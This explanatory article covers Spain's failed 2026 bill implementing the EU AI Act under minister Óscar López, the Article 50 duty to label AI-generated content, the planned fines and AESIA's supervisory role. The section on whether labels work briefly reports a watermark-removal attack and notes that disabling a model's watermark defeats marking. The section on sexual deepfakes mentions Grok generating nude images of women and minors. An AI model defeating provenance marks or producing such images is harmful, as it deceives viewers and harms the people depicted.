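# Óscar López and Spain's AI governance and content-labelling bill

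## Óscar López, the EU AI Act and what happened to the Spanish bill

Óscar López is a Spanish Socialist politician who became Minister for Digital Transformation and Civil Service in September 2024. His ministry wrote the bill that would have implemented the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in Spain. The Act applies directly in every member state, but it leaves each country to choose its own supervisors and write its own rules on penalties. The Spanish bill did both, and its penalties included fines for unlabelled AI-generated images, audio or video.

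The government approved a preliminary text on 11 March 2025 (the 2025 draft) and a revised one on 26 May 2026 (the 2026 bill). The 2026 bill went to Congress, the lower house of parliament, which had not passed it when Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez dissolved parliament in October 2026. The bill lapsed and can return only if someone reintroduces it from the start. The Socialists lost the election on 29 November.

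### López's career

López came to technology policy from party work. He entered Congress in 2004 as a member for Segovia, led the Socialist party (PSOE) in the region of Castile and León from 2008 to 2012, and then ran the national party's internal affairs for two years as organisation secretary. In 2015 and 2016 he led the Socialist group in the Senate. He was Prime Minister Sánchez's chief of staff from July 2021 until he replaced José Luis Escrivá as minister on 6 September 2024.

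Three months after joining the cabinet, López also became leader of the PSOE in the Madrid region. He is the party's candidate for the regional presidency in May 2027, against the incumbent, Isabel Díaz Ayuso of the conservative People's Party (PP). For most of the bill's existence, the minister in charge of it was therefore also campaigning against the PP in Madrid.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

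The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, places more duties on riskier systems and bans some practices outright. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública gave examples of banned practices when it presented the 2025 draft in *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025). One was a chatbot that identifies gambling addicts and uses subliminal techniques to draw them onto a betting site. Another was scoring people on their social behaviour to refuse them loans or grants.

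High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. They include AI used in fields the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit, border control and the courts, and AI that serves as a safety component in products like lifts or toys. The provider (whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name) must have a risk-management system, technical documentation and a means of human oversight. Deployers, who use a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, also have duties. Article 50 adds transparency obligations for certain systems, including the duty to label AI-generated or manipulated content. Most other uses of AI carry few or no obligations.

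A company in Spain owes these duties whatever the Spanish parliament does, but enforcement depends partly on national law. The August dossier from the documentation department of the Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), explains that each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems and can order measures or impose fines. Each must also name at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify systems. The Act sets the maximum fines and leaves inspection and penalty procedures to national law.

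The Spanish government argued that Spain needed an act of parliament because only a norm with the rank of law, not a ministerial order, can define infringements, grade the penalties and give an authority the power to punish. It made this argument in the explanatory memorandum to the bill, which the Congreso de los Diputados published as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The bill left out whatever EU law reserves to the European Commission, such as the supervision of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run.

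The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with a staggered timetable, and the EU has since changed part of it. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures made compliance harder than expected. Spain was one of the countries that still had no law to enforce the Act at that point.

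| Date | What begins to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 50 | Date kept, with exceptions below |
| 2 December 2026 | Article 50(2) marking for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Four extra months |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | New |
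| 2 August 2027 | At least one national regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment for AI, in operation | One year later |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive fields | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems covered by product-safety law | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026. Article 50, which covers labelling, mostly kept that date. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* also states that the transparency obligations have applied since then, despite the longer deadlines for high-risk systems. The exception was Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark synthetic output so that machines can detect it. For systems already on sale, providers had four extra months to comply,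 until 2 December 2026.

### From the 2025 draft to Congress

In Spain, the cabinet approves a government bill twice before parliament receives it. It first approves a draft, the *anteproyecto*, which then goes to a public hearing and to advisory bodies for their opinions. The ministry revises the text, and the cabinet approves it again as a *proyecto de ley*, or bill. In Congress, a committee normally examines the bill and the parties' amendments before the full house votes. The text then goes to the Senate.

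On 11 March 2025, Spain's cabinet gave the draft AI law its first approval. The ministry said that day that the draft still had to return to cabinet and then go to parliament, so the fines reported in headlines were only proposals. Some press reports that month wrongly said that Congress had passed the law.

The government had chosen the urgent procedure, which shortens the deadlines for the preparatory steps, and the public hearing closed on 26 March 2025. But the cabinet's second approval came more than fourteen months after its first. López's ministry gave no reason for the gap when it announced the bill (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana*, 2026).

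The government evidently spent some of that time rewriting the bill. The 2026 version had a chapter on the central government's use of AI, with an inventory of the AI systems used in administrative procedures and an "AI delegate" to coordinate how the rules are applied. The ministry attributed this chapter to numerous requests in the public hearing and acknowledged that it did not come from the AI Act. The chapter fits poorly with the explanatory memorandum, where the government maintained that the bill added no requirements to those of the Act.

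The Spanish government may also have delayed its bill to wait for a deal in Brussels, though the ministry's announcement does not link the two. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add the ban on sexual deepfakes to the AI Act, a change Spain had pushed for with French support. The Spanish cabinet approved its bill nineteen days later, before the Omnibus was final. Germany benefited from finishing later. According to the August dossier of the Congreso de los Diputados, the German implementing law of 28 July 2026 already included the Omnibus changes.

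Spain was not unusually late compared with its neighbours. The same dossier describes a French bill still in parliament and an Italian law of September 2025 that left much of the adaptation to later decrees. Ireland had designated its authorities in July 2025, but its bill on penalties and a new AI office reached parliament only in June 2026. Germany was the only one of the four countries that had completed a law covering both supervisors and penalties.

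### Why it became an organic law

When the text came back to cabinet, it had become an organic law, the category that the Spanish constitution reserves for matters such as fundamental rights and the electoral system. An organic law needs an absolute majority of Congress, 176 of 350 members, in a final vote on the whole text, while an ordinary law needs only more votes in favour than against.

The ministry did not explain the change in its announcement, but the bill contains a good reason for it. Under the 2025 draft, the Central Electoral Board would have supervised AI systems that affect elections. The 2026 bill gave supervision of the high-risk ones to AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, by adding a provision to the electoral law of 1985. That law is organic, so an ordinary law could not have amended it. Another clause lists the articles that have organic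 status, which suggests that the government regarded much of the remaining text as ordinary law.

The higher threshold would have been hard to meet. Sánchez governed without a majority of his own, and the PP, the far-right party Vox and the Catalan party Junts could defeat him together. Those three parties won 177 seats in 2023, and all the others won 173. If all three had opposed the AI bill, it would have failed. If only the PP and Vox had opposed it, the government would still have needed Junts's support. The seat counts don't show whether any of the three meant to vote against the bill.

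### Reactions and amendments

On 8 June 2026 the Bureau of Congress, which manages the chamber's business, sent bill 121/000096 to the Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation Committee. It gave the parties fifteen working days, until 30 June, to table amendments. Congress's August dossier records the referral but no later step, so it doesn't show which amendments the parties tabled or whether the Bureau extended the deadline. An extension would have been normal. *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), an article by the Spanish non-profit newsroom Civio, describes most of the measures that fell with that parliament as stuck in committee, in amendment periods that ran for months or even years.

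The closest evidence of a party position comes from a different vote. El Cronista's *El Congreso regulará la Inteligencia Artificial* reports that Congress approved a non-binding Socialist motion urging the government to regulate AI in line with European rules, by 180 votes to 32 with 135 abstentions. The totals would fit an abstention by the PP, which had 137 seats after the 2023 election, and a vote against by Vox, which had 33, but this is an inference from the numbers. A party that abstains on a statement of principle can also still oppose inspections and fines.

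The government reported receiving comments from citizens, companies, civil organisations, the judiciary and academics during the public hearing, but its memorandum included no tally of who was for and who against. One professional body, the Spanish association of tax advisers (AEDAF), also drafted its own amendments in *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026). Tax advisers had an obvious interest in the bill because a clause near the end would have amended the General Tax Law to strengthen the confidentiality of the algorithms and AI systems that the authorities use against tax fraud. AEDAF cannot table amendments itself and needs members of parliament to take them up.

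### The dissolution and the election

Sánchez called the election on Monday 5 October 2026. Three days earlier, the PP, Vox and Junts had voted down two government decrees on rented housing, as González Senosiain (2026) recounts in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*. His speech announcing the election lasted more than nine minutes, and he spent one sentence, about five seconds, on AI. The cabinet approved the dissolution of parliament that morning, and that decree took effect when it was published the next day.

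González Senosiain states on AIthropology Lab, a small website, that the dissolution made the AI governance bill lapse. This is consistent with the general rule. Civio counted 89 government bills pending on the Congress website at the dissolution, along with 220 proposals from parliamentary groups and other sources, and reported that all of them lapsed. To be revived, a bill must be presented again and go through the whole parliamentary procedure. The 2026 committee stage therefore has no legal effect, although a new government could reuse the wording.

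The PP won the election of 29 November with 134 seats and Vox took 52, according to El Español's *Los españoles echan a Sánchez* (2026). Together they have 186, ten more than they need for a majority. Support for both the PP and the PSOE fell compared with 2023, and *Claves del 29N* (Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán, 2026) attributes the right's return to dominance to the rise of Vox. The PP leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, is expected to become prime minister. Sánchez resigned as PSOE leader the day after the vote.

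López was still in office as an acting minister in the first week of December, because a Spanish cabinet stays on after an election until its successor takes over. On 1 December the acting government spokesperson, Elma Saiz, announced that contacts over the handover would begin within days, as Costoya (2026) reported in *El Gobierno prepara el traspaso de poderes «con rigor y responsabilidad»*. On 6 December Diario de León's *Carlos Cuerpo planea retirarse a su casa tras dejar el Gobierno* (2026) still treated the deputy prime minister's departure as upcoming. The Madrid Socialists announced that López would devote himself "100%" to the region, according to Europa Press' *PSOE-M destaca que mantienen escaños* (2026). Europa Press' *Óscar López y Mónica García pierden el altavoz Consejo de Ministros* (2026) notes that, without a cabinet post, he will face Ayuso with no institutional platform.

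As of early December, neither the PP nor Vox was known to have said anything about reviving the bill. The ministry that wrote it may also disappear. Two weeks before the vote, El Español's *La élite europea en política digital* (2026) noted that the next government would have to decide whether to keep a digital ministry, which only six of Europe's sixteen most influential countries have. Feijóo's government can drop López's text, but the AI Act will still require it to designate supervisors and set penalties.

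## The duty to label AI-generated content and the fines for breaking it

The duty to label AI-generated content comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, so it has bound companies in Spain since August 2026 and still applies even though the Spanish bill failed. López's ministry tried to add a fine for breaking it. Both the 2025 draft and the 2026 bill classed a missing label as a serious infringement, the middle of three categories. Reuters and other outlets instead reported the maximum fine for the top category.

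### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 divides the labelling duty between the provider, who makes an AI tool, and whoever publishes something with it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The mark can be a watermark hidden in the pixels or a note in the file's metadata, so viewers may never see it. It must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take the cost into account. They don't have to mark the output if the tool only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged.

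A deployer who makes a deepfake must clearly disclose that it is artificial, no later than when someone first sees or hears it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing picture of a fire at the Prado that never happened would count. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, in *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley para un uso* (2025), used a looser description that included fakes of people who do not exist. An invented face resembles no existing person, so it probably falls outside the Act's definition.

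Deployers must disclose that text is AI-generated only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper, for example, need not label AI-drafted articles that its editors have checked.

If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Private individuals who use AI for personal purposes don't have to label content, because they don't count as deployers. Uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime are also exempt.

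Article 50 doesn't prescribe a particular watermark or label. For specifics, companies can turn to a code of practice and to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), which interpret the article. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* points out that both came late. The Commission published the guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty began, and its AI Office had finished the code only six weeks earlier.

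The code covers how providers mark AI-generated content and how deployers label it. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single technique was reliable enough. The Commission has also proposed standard "AI-generated" icons (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Commission must assess whether following it is enough to comply with Article 50. If the Commission decides it is not, it can impose common rules.

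### The fines in the two Spanish texts

Spanish law sorts administrative infringements into very serious, serious and minor. López's 2025 draft and 2026 bill both classed a provider's failure to mark AI-generated output and a deployer's failure to disclose a deepfake as serious. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública set a minimum and a maximum fine for each category in Article 13 of the 2025 draft. Article 30 of the 2026 bill, which the Congreso de los Diputados published in June, kept only the maximums. Fines expressed as percentages are based on worldwide turnover in the previous year.

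| Infringement | 2025 draft | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious: banned AI practices | €7,500,001 to €35 million, or 2% to 7% | Up to €35 million or 7% |
| Very serious: high-risk systems, such as failing to report a serious incident | €7,500,001 to €15 million, or 2% to 3% | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| Serious, including missing labels | €500,001 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% | Up to €7.5 million or 1% |
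| Minor | €6,000 to €500,000, or 0.5% to 1% | Up to €500,000 or 0.5% |

On 11 March 2025 Reuters reported that failing to label AI content would be a serious offence, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Reuters classified the offence correctly, but those fines were for banned practices. Crónica Económica, a Spanish news site, gave the correct range of €500,000 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% of turnover. The ministry's announcement may have caused the confusion, because it prominently gave the €35 million figure for banned systems and later called the labelling infringement serious without repeating the amount.

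A fine of 7% of turnover for a missing label would also have broken EU law. Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for breaches of Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. The fines in both Spanish texts were well below that limit.

The 2026 bill was milder than the 2025 draft in most respects. It had no minimum fines, and it halved the turnover cap for serious infringements. It also dropped the rule that a second serious infringement of the same kind within two years became very serious, and made repetition just one factor in setting the fine. It's unclear what a repeat offender with an ordinary image generator would have paid under the draft, because it set fines for very serious infringements only where banned or high-risk systems were involved.

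The 2025 draft allowed an authority to suspend a case against a small or medium-sized firm, and to close it without a fine if the firm fixed the problem and compensated any victims. The 2026 bill kept a similar option only for minor infringements, and a missing label would not have counted as one.

Article 17 of the 2026 bill also contained a drafting error. It described the provider's duty to mark synthetic content but cited paragraph 1 of Article 50, which is about chatbots, instead of paragraph 2. The 2025 draft had cited the correct paragraph. Spanish law requires a precise definition of each infringement, so a provider could have used the error to contest a fine. The data protection agency, AEPD (2026), had already complained that an intermediate version did not make clear whether "transparency" meant Article 50 or something wider.

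### What a company would have paid

The maximum fine for a large company was the fixed sum or the percentage, whichever was higher. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the authority could use the lower of the two.

A company with €1 billion in turnover that published an unlabelled deepfake would have faced a fine of €10 million to €20 million under the 2025 draft. The percentage range would have applied because 2% of its turnover, €20 million, is more than €7.5 million. Under the 2026 bill, the maximum would have been €10 million, or 1% of turnover, which is again more than the fixed sum. For a small firm with €2 million in turnover, the percentages give lower figures than the fixed sums.

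| | Turnover of €1 billion | Small firm, turnover of €2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft | €10 million to €20 million | €20,000 to €40,000 |
| 2026 bill | Up to €10 million | Up to €20,000 |
| EU ceiling for Article 50 | Up to €30 million | Up to €60,000 |
| At the 7% in the headlines | Up to €70 million | Up to €140,000 |

Actual fines would probably have been lower than the maximums, because authorities had to weigh the harm, the intent and the offender's cooperation. The 2026 bill also gave a 25% discount for admitting responsibility and another 25% for paying before the decision. Together, these discounts would have cut the large company's maximum to €5 million.

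### Four hard cases

Suppose a political party publishes an AI video of a rival leader lounging on a pile of public money. If the video is so absurd that nobody could take it for real, it is not a deepfake and the party does not have to disclose that it used AI. If the leader looks and sounds real, the party can use the lighter duty only when the satire is evident. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the Commission's guidelines imply that any ambiguity rules out this exception. A realistic fake confession that ends with a joke would be risky without a full label.

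A party is not a company, and probably not a small firm in the legal sense, so the percentages would not have applied. The party would have faced a fine of at least €500,001 under the 2025 draft, but the authority could have set a much smaller one under the 2026 bill.

Whether a retouched advertisement needs a label depends on whether the edit changes what people believe about the product. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises that routine touch-ups are exempt, but that making a product look better than it is probably isn't. A hotel could brighten a photo of a room without labelling it, but would probably need a label if it used AI to add a sea view.

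A private person who posts a fake video of a minister on a personal account does not have to label it, however many people watch it. The person must label it if the post is part of their work, as with an influencer's paid promotion. In both cases, the company that provides the video tool must mark the output, and other laws, such as those protecting a person's honour, still apply.

The labelling duty is weakest when someone crops the label out of a clip and reshares it. The original deployer has complied, and the person resharing the clip is not a deployer under the wording of Article 50 because they did not use AI to make it. Neither the Act's labelling rules nor the Spanish bill made removing a label an infringement in itself. The only safeguard left is the machine-readable mark, which can survive cropping if it is a watermark in the pixels.

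### Do labels work?

Watermarks can be fragile too. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked image watermarks without knowing how each one worked. After the attack, detectors recognised the most resistant type in only 43% of cases.

A mark that survives is also of little use if platforms don't show it to viewers. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it did so in the description. In a larger test the same year by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, platforms correctly labelled about 30% of 516 posts.

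These tests measured compliance with voluntary promises before the duty applied, and the grace period for existing systems has only just ended, so it's too early to know how much the law will help. It won't fix everything the tests found, because Article 50 applies to providers and deployers but not to a platform that only hosts a clip and drops its metadata. The code's layered approach is the best available solution to the removal problem, because someone who strips the metadata still has to defeat the watermark, which takes more skill than most people resharing a clip have.

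Labels that people do see may change their minds less than lawmakers hope. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written policy arguments to about 1,600 Americans. Most of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the label did not make the arguments less persuasive. The study is weaker evidence against labels on deepfakes, because a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but viewers learn from a label on a fake video that the event did not happen.

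Most small firms use AI tools rather than build them, so their main task is to add a visible notice to the deepfakes they publish. According to FEDIL, they don't have to label content published before the duty began. They can still fairly object that they have to learn a new set of rules, and that the guidance came out only weeks before the duty took effect. The 2026 bill would have been fairer to them if it had kept the draft's provision letting them correct a first mistake.

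Defenders of Article 50 can answer concerns about free expression by pointing out that it bans no content and accommodates satire. But the satire must be "evidently" satirical, so an authority would have to decide whether a political joke was obvious enough, possibly during an election campaign. A party facing a fine of up to €7.5 million might label everything or publish less. Clear examples in the guidelines can reduce that risk, but the authority would still have to judge individual cases.

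The labelling duty is hardest to enforce against anonymous makers. To address this, the Act requires the tool to mark its output, even when nobody knows who made the content. This fails when the maker runs a downloadable model and switches off the watermark. The 2026 bill would have let authorities ask tax and social security offices for data to identify a suspect, which might have exposed a business in Spain but not an unknown account abroad. The duty therefore works better on companies, media and parties with reputations to protect than on people who set out to deceive.

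### Sexual deepfakes and the bill on minors

Labelling a sexual deepfake does not make it lawful. The EU bans the systems that produce such images rather than relying on Article 50. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública linked Spain's push for that ban to the nude images of women and minors that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had created. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that the ban now applies.

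According to the recitals to the European Union's amending law, providers may not sell systems intended to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. They also may not sell a general-purpose image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless it has reasonable safeguards. Deployers may not use any system to make such material. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions, not cartoonish ones.

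Article 14 of the 2026 bill listed the eight original bans by letter and did not include the new ones, which were not yet law. Unless parliament amended the article, Spain would have no matching fine for the ban its government had promoted.

The AI Act also probably doesn't reach a teenager who makes a nude fake of a classmate at home, because that is personal use. Criminal law has to cover such cases, and the government proposed a specific offence in a separate bill on protecting minors in digital environments, which the cabinet sent to parliament in March 2025. A new Article 173 bis of the Penal Code would have set a prison term of one to two years for anyone who spread realistic AI-generated images or audio of a person in sexual or seriously degrading situations, without that person's permission and with intent to harm their moral integrity. The offence would have protected adults as well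 as minors and had no exception for labelled images.

Under the same bill, children would have had to be 16 instead of 14 to consent to the use of their personal data, and therefore to open a social media account on their own. In February 2026 Sánchez promised to go further and ban under-16s from social media. López's ministry was one of several that proposed the bill and worked on the government's age-verification tool, but the justice minister, Félix Bolaños, led the work on the criminal provisions. Like the AI bill, the bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved.

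Victims can still use existing law. Derecho Artificial, a Spanish legal site, highlights a decision in which the data protection agency treated synthetic images as personal data. The agency can therefore act against someone who spreads a fake without consent, whether or not the fake is labelled.

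## AESIA and the division of supervision among Spanish authorities

The 2026 bill would have put AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, in charge of the labelling duty and most other AI Act rules that fall to national authorities. The data protection authorities, the judges' governing body, three financial supervisors and the existing product-safety authorities would have shared the rest. AESIA still advises companies and trains officials, but without the law it probably cannot fine anyone for breaking the Act.

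### A young agency in A Coruña

The government chose A Coruña as AESIA's seat in December 2022, partly to attract skilled workers to Galicia and slow its population loss, as the trade site ESMARTCITY (2022) reported. It approved the agency's statute in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. Ignasi Belda became the first director general in June 2024, and staff began working in the city in February 2025. Alberto Gago now runs the agency.

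AESIA has its own legal personality and assets, but it is under the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, in López's ministry. Under a transitional rule in its statute (BOE, 2025), the ministry pays AESIA's costs until a law gives the agency its own budget.

In August 2026 the cabinet allowed AESIA to sign agreements and contracts worth about €6.7 million over three years. The breakdown in the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026) includes €2.25 million for management support, €2 million for university chairs in AI and €1.5 million for a regulatory sandbox. It has no line for inspections, although the agency's own staff could carry those out.

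AESIA has been slow to hire. The government told Congress that it expected the agency to have 80 employees by 2025, according to La Voz de Ibiza. AESIA opened a competition for permanent contract staff in March 2025, and almost eleven months later the selection panel was still proposing candidates to exclude (AESIA, *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo*, 2026). The director awarded permanent posts, apparently in the same competition, on 1 July 2026.

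The government also told Congress that AESIA would start inspecting on 2 February 2025, twelve days before the agency began in-person work in A Coruña. This forecast doesn't show that any inspection took place.

Much of the work AESIA publicised in autumn 2026 was advice and training. It advised visiting officials from Poland and Lithuania on applying the Act (Código Cero, *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania*, 2026), although Spain had no implementing law of its own. In October, Gago told companies that regulation should become a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation (Código Cero, *A AESIA alíase coas empresas*, 2026).

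In November 2023, before AESIA had a director, the government created a pilot sandbox where companies could try to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal. AESIA later published practical guides that drew on the pilot.

Under the final Act, the authority and the provider agree on a plan for each sandbox project. The provider then develops and tests the system under supervision before selling it, and the authority gives legal guidance and helps identify risks. The 2026 bill required AESIA to set up the sandbox that every member state must have by August 2027, and allowed other supervisors to create more in their own fields. The EU deadline still applies, and AESIA's spending plan includes money for a sandbox in 2027 and 2028.

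### Who would have supervised what

Article 5 of the 2026 bill divided supervision by field. In the memorandum that the Congreso de los Diputados published with the bill, the government said it had chosen a decentralised system so that each supervisor would have the necessary expertise. The AI Act also limited the government's choice, because it assigns AI in regulated products to the authorities for those products, recognises the role of financial supervisors, and requires special guarantees of independence for supervision in policing, borders, justice and elections.

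| Authority | Banned practices | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools | Critical infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services, radio equipment, and the Article 50 duties, including labelling |
| Data protection agency (AEPD) and its regional counterparts | Mass collection of face images, sorting people by race, religion or similar traits from biometric data | Migration, asylum and borders, and most biometric identification |
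| General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) | Predicting crime from a person's profile alone, live biometric identification by police in public places | Courts and law enforcement, including their use of biometrics |
| Bank of Spain | None | Credit scoring by the institutions it supervises |
| Securities regulator (CNMV) | None | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Insurance directorate | None | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
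| Existing product-safety authorities | None | AI in products such as toys and lifts |

AESIA would also have supervised anything the bill did not assign to another authority, including practices the EU banned later. It would therefore have supervised the new ban on sexual deepfake tools, though the bill set no fine for breaking it. The cabinet could have named a different authority, on a proposal from the Secretary of State.

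A Spanish company that built a hiring tool on a general-purpose model would have answered to AESIA for the tool, while the model's developer would have answered to the European Commission.

The 2026 bill moved supervision of AI systems meant to influence how people vote from the Central Electoral Board to AESIA. The change did not cover tools that parties use only to organise their campaigns.

This transfer would have taken effect only once AESIA had a new legal form. Because the AI Act requires particular independence in this field, the delay looks like an admission that AESIA was not yet independent enough. In the meantime, no authority would have been expressly responsible for these systems. AESIA could perhaps have supervised them by default, but that would have defeated the purpose of the delay.

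### What would have happened to a complaint

If, ten days before an election, a party published a realistic AI-generated video of a rival candidate taking a bribe and did not label it, AESIA would not need its new legal form to act. The labelling duty comes from Article 50, not from the rules on high-risk election systems.

Any person or organisation with reason to believe that someone had broken the AI Act could have complained, whether or not the video harmed them. AESIA was to receive all complaints through a single window and forward those meant for other authorities within ten working days, but it would have kept a complaint about this video.

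AESIA could then have asked for more information, carried out an inspection, ordered the party to correct the breach, or closed the case and given its reasons. If it did not know who was behind the video, it could have opened preliminary inquiries and demanded information from suspects. With enough evidence, it would have started penalty proceedings on its own authority. If the decision could affect another supervisor's field, such as data protection, AESIA would first have had to ask that supervisor for an opinion, which would have been due within ten working days.

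In urgent cases, AESIA could have taken provisional measures for up to three months before proceedings began. But the bill listed measures aimed at AI systems rather than content, such as blocking a system's sale, disabling it, returning it to its provider and warning its users. Disabling the video generator would have affected all its other users and left the fake online. The list was not exhaustive, so AESIA might have argued that it could order the video's removal. AESIA would have had a firmer legal basis for ordering the missing label to be added, because the bill expressly allowed it to demand corrections after a complaint.

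AESIA would have had eighteen months to decide a case about a missing label. If it missed that deadline, the case would have expired, but AESIA could have opened a new one within the three-year limitation period. A fine would probably have come long after the vote. Only a quick order to label the video could have helped voters, and the bill set no deadline for issuing one.

AESIA would have published the penalty within fifteen working days of receiving the details. It could have named the penalised party unless that party was a private individual, because published decisions had to leave out personal data.

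Under Article 9, filing a complaint did not make someone a party to the penalty proceedings, so it gave them no right to see the file or challenge the outcome. The government treated complaints as a way to detect breaches rather than as a remedy for victims. The candidate in the video might still have claimed party status under general administrative law, because the case affected their own rights. Employees who reported their employer would have had whistleblower protection.

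### The state's own use of AI

The bill's chapter on public-sector AI covered the central government and its agencies, but not the regions, which run most of Spain's schools and hospitals. It required each body to provide up-to-date information about the AI it used.

Each entry in the planned inventory of AI systems had to include at least the system's provider, deployer and category, but did not have to include what the system decided or how often it was wrong. The exceptions were broad, covering defence, national security, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, fraud detection and systems still in development.

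Each body also had to appoint an AI delegate, a permanent employee with technical and legal knowledge. The delegate would have overseen compliance and advised on assessments of discrimination and fundamental rights. In La Moncloa's slides, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, the government also gave the delegate the job of helping to launch new AI projects in each ministry, which would have left the delegate badly placed to object to them.

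The tax authority would have kept most of its secrecy. The bill's clause on anti-fraud algorithms applied whenever disclosure could make a system less effective, so taxpayers could not have seen the system that selected them for inspection. The legal site El Derecho criticised this clause in *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because people could evade a system whose rules they knew, but the bill provided no independent check to compensate.

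If a public body broke the AI Act, the supervisor would have issued a warning and ordered it to stop or repair the breach, but could not have fined it. The AI Act lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies, and Spanish data protection law already treats them the same way. A fine on a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another. The bill also allowed disciplinary action against officials and let the supervisor impose stronger corrective measures on a body that had ignored earlier warnings.

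This is a good argument against fines, but without them public bodies face few consequences for breaking the rules. Police forces, border authorities and benefit offices use some of the systems that can harm people most. The bill required AESIA to publish penalties but did not make clear whether a warning counted as one. Publishing every warning would have taken little effort and given public bodies a stronger reason to comply.

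### Was AESIA independent enough?

The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, as the August dossier of the Congreso de los Diputados explains. AESIA's position makes this independence hard to guarantee. Its governing council includes six ministry representatives, according to ESMARTCITY (2025), and it depends on López's ministry for funding. It would also have supervised AI that the same ministry used.

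Gago's public statements do little to suggest distance from the government. In La Región's *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté hoy “desbocada”* (2026), he praised the government's work on AI and said Spain was on the right path. Nothing in AESIA's current structure would reassure a company or an opposition party that suspected ministers of directing him, although his praise is not evidence that they do.

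The bill required the government to begin turning AESIA into a more autonomous body within six months of the law's entry into force. The new rules had to protect the agency from outside instructions, set its directors' terms, limit the grounds for dismissing them and guarantee enough resources.

The government's memorandum described six months as the deadline for completing the change, but the provision only required the government to start the process by then. AESIA could have fined companies from the day after the law's publication, while its independence had no final deadline. The objection is therefore sound, and the government partly accepted it by making AESIA wait before supervising election systems. It should have required the same wait for cases involving ministries and political parties.

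### Many supervisors and few inspectors

The division of work would have confused some companies. A bank would have dealt with AESIA over software that screens job applicants, the Bank of Spain over its credit scoring, and the data protection agency over the personal data in both. AESIA would have supervised emotion recognition in shops, the data protection agency at borders, and the judiciary council in police stations.

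In the government's defence, a single regulator would have had to build expertise in banking, medicine and policing, and the AI Act ruled out complete centralisation. The bill also tried to reduce confusion through the single complaints window and a joint committee chaired by AESIA. It barred authorities from punishing the same offender twice for the same facts on the same legal grounds. But the committee's decisions would not have bound the judiciary council or the independent regulators, so nobody could have settled a serious disagreement between them.

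The shortage of staff was a bigger problem. Under the bill, only career civil servants or people with the legal status of a public authority could carry out inspections. The permanent contract staff that AESIA hired in 2026 would not have qualified automatically. AESIA, a small new agency, would also have had to take over AI supervision from much larger product-safety authorities if they said they lacked the means to do it. The consultancy BDO describes the data protection agency as under growing pressure from complaints, so it was not an obvious source of help.

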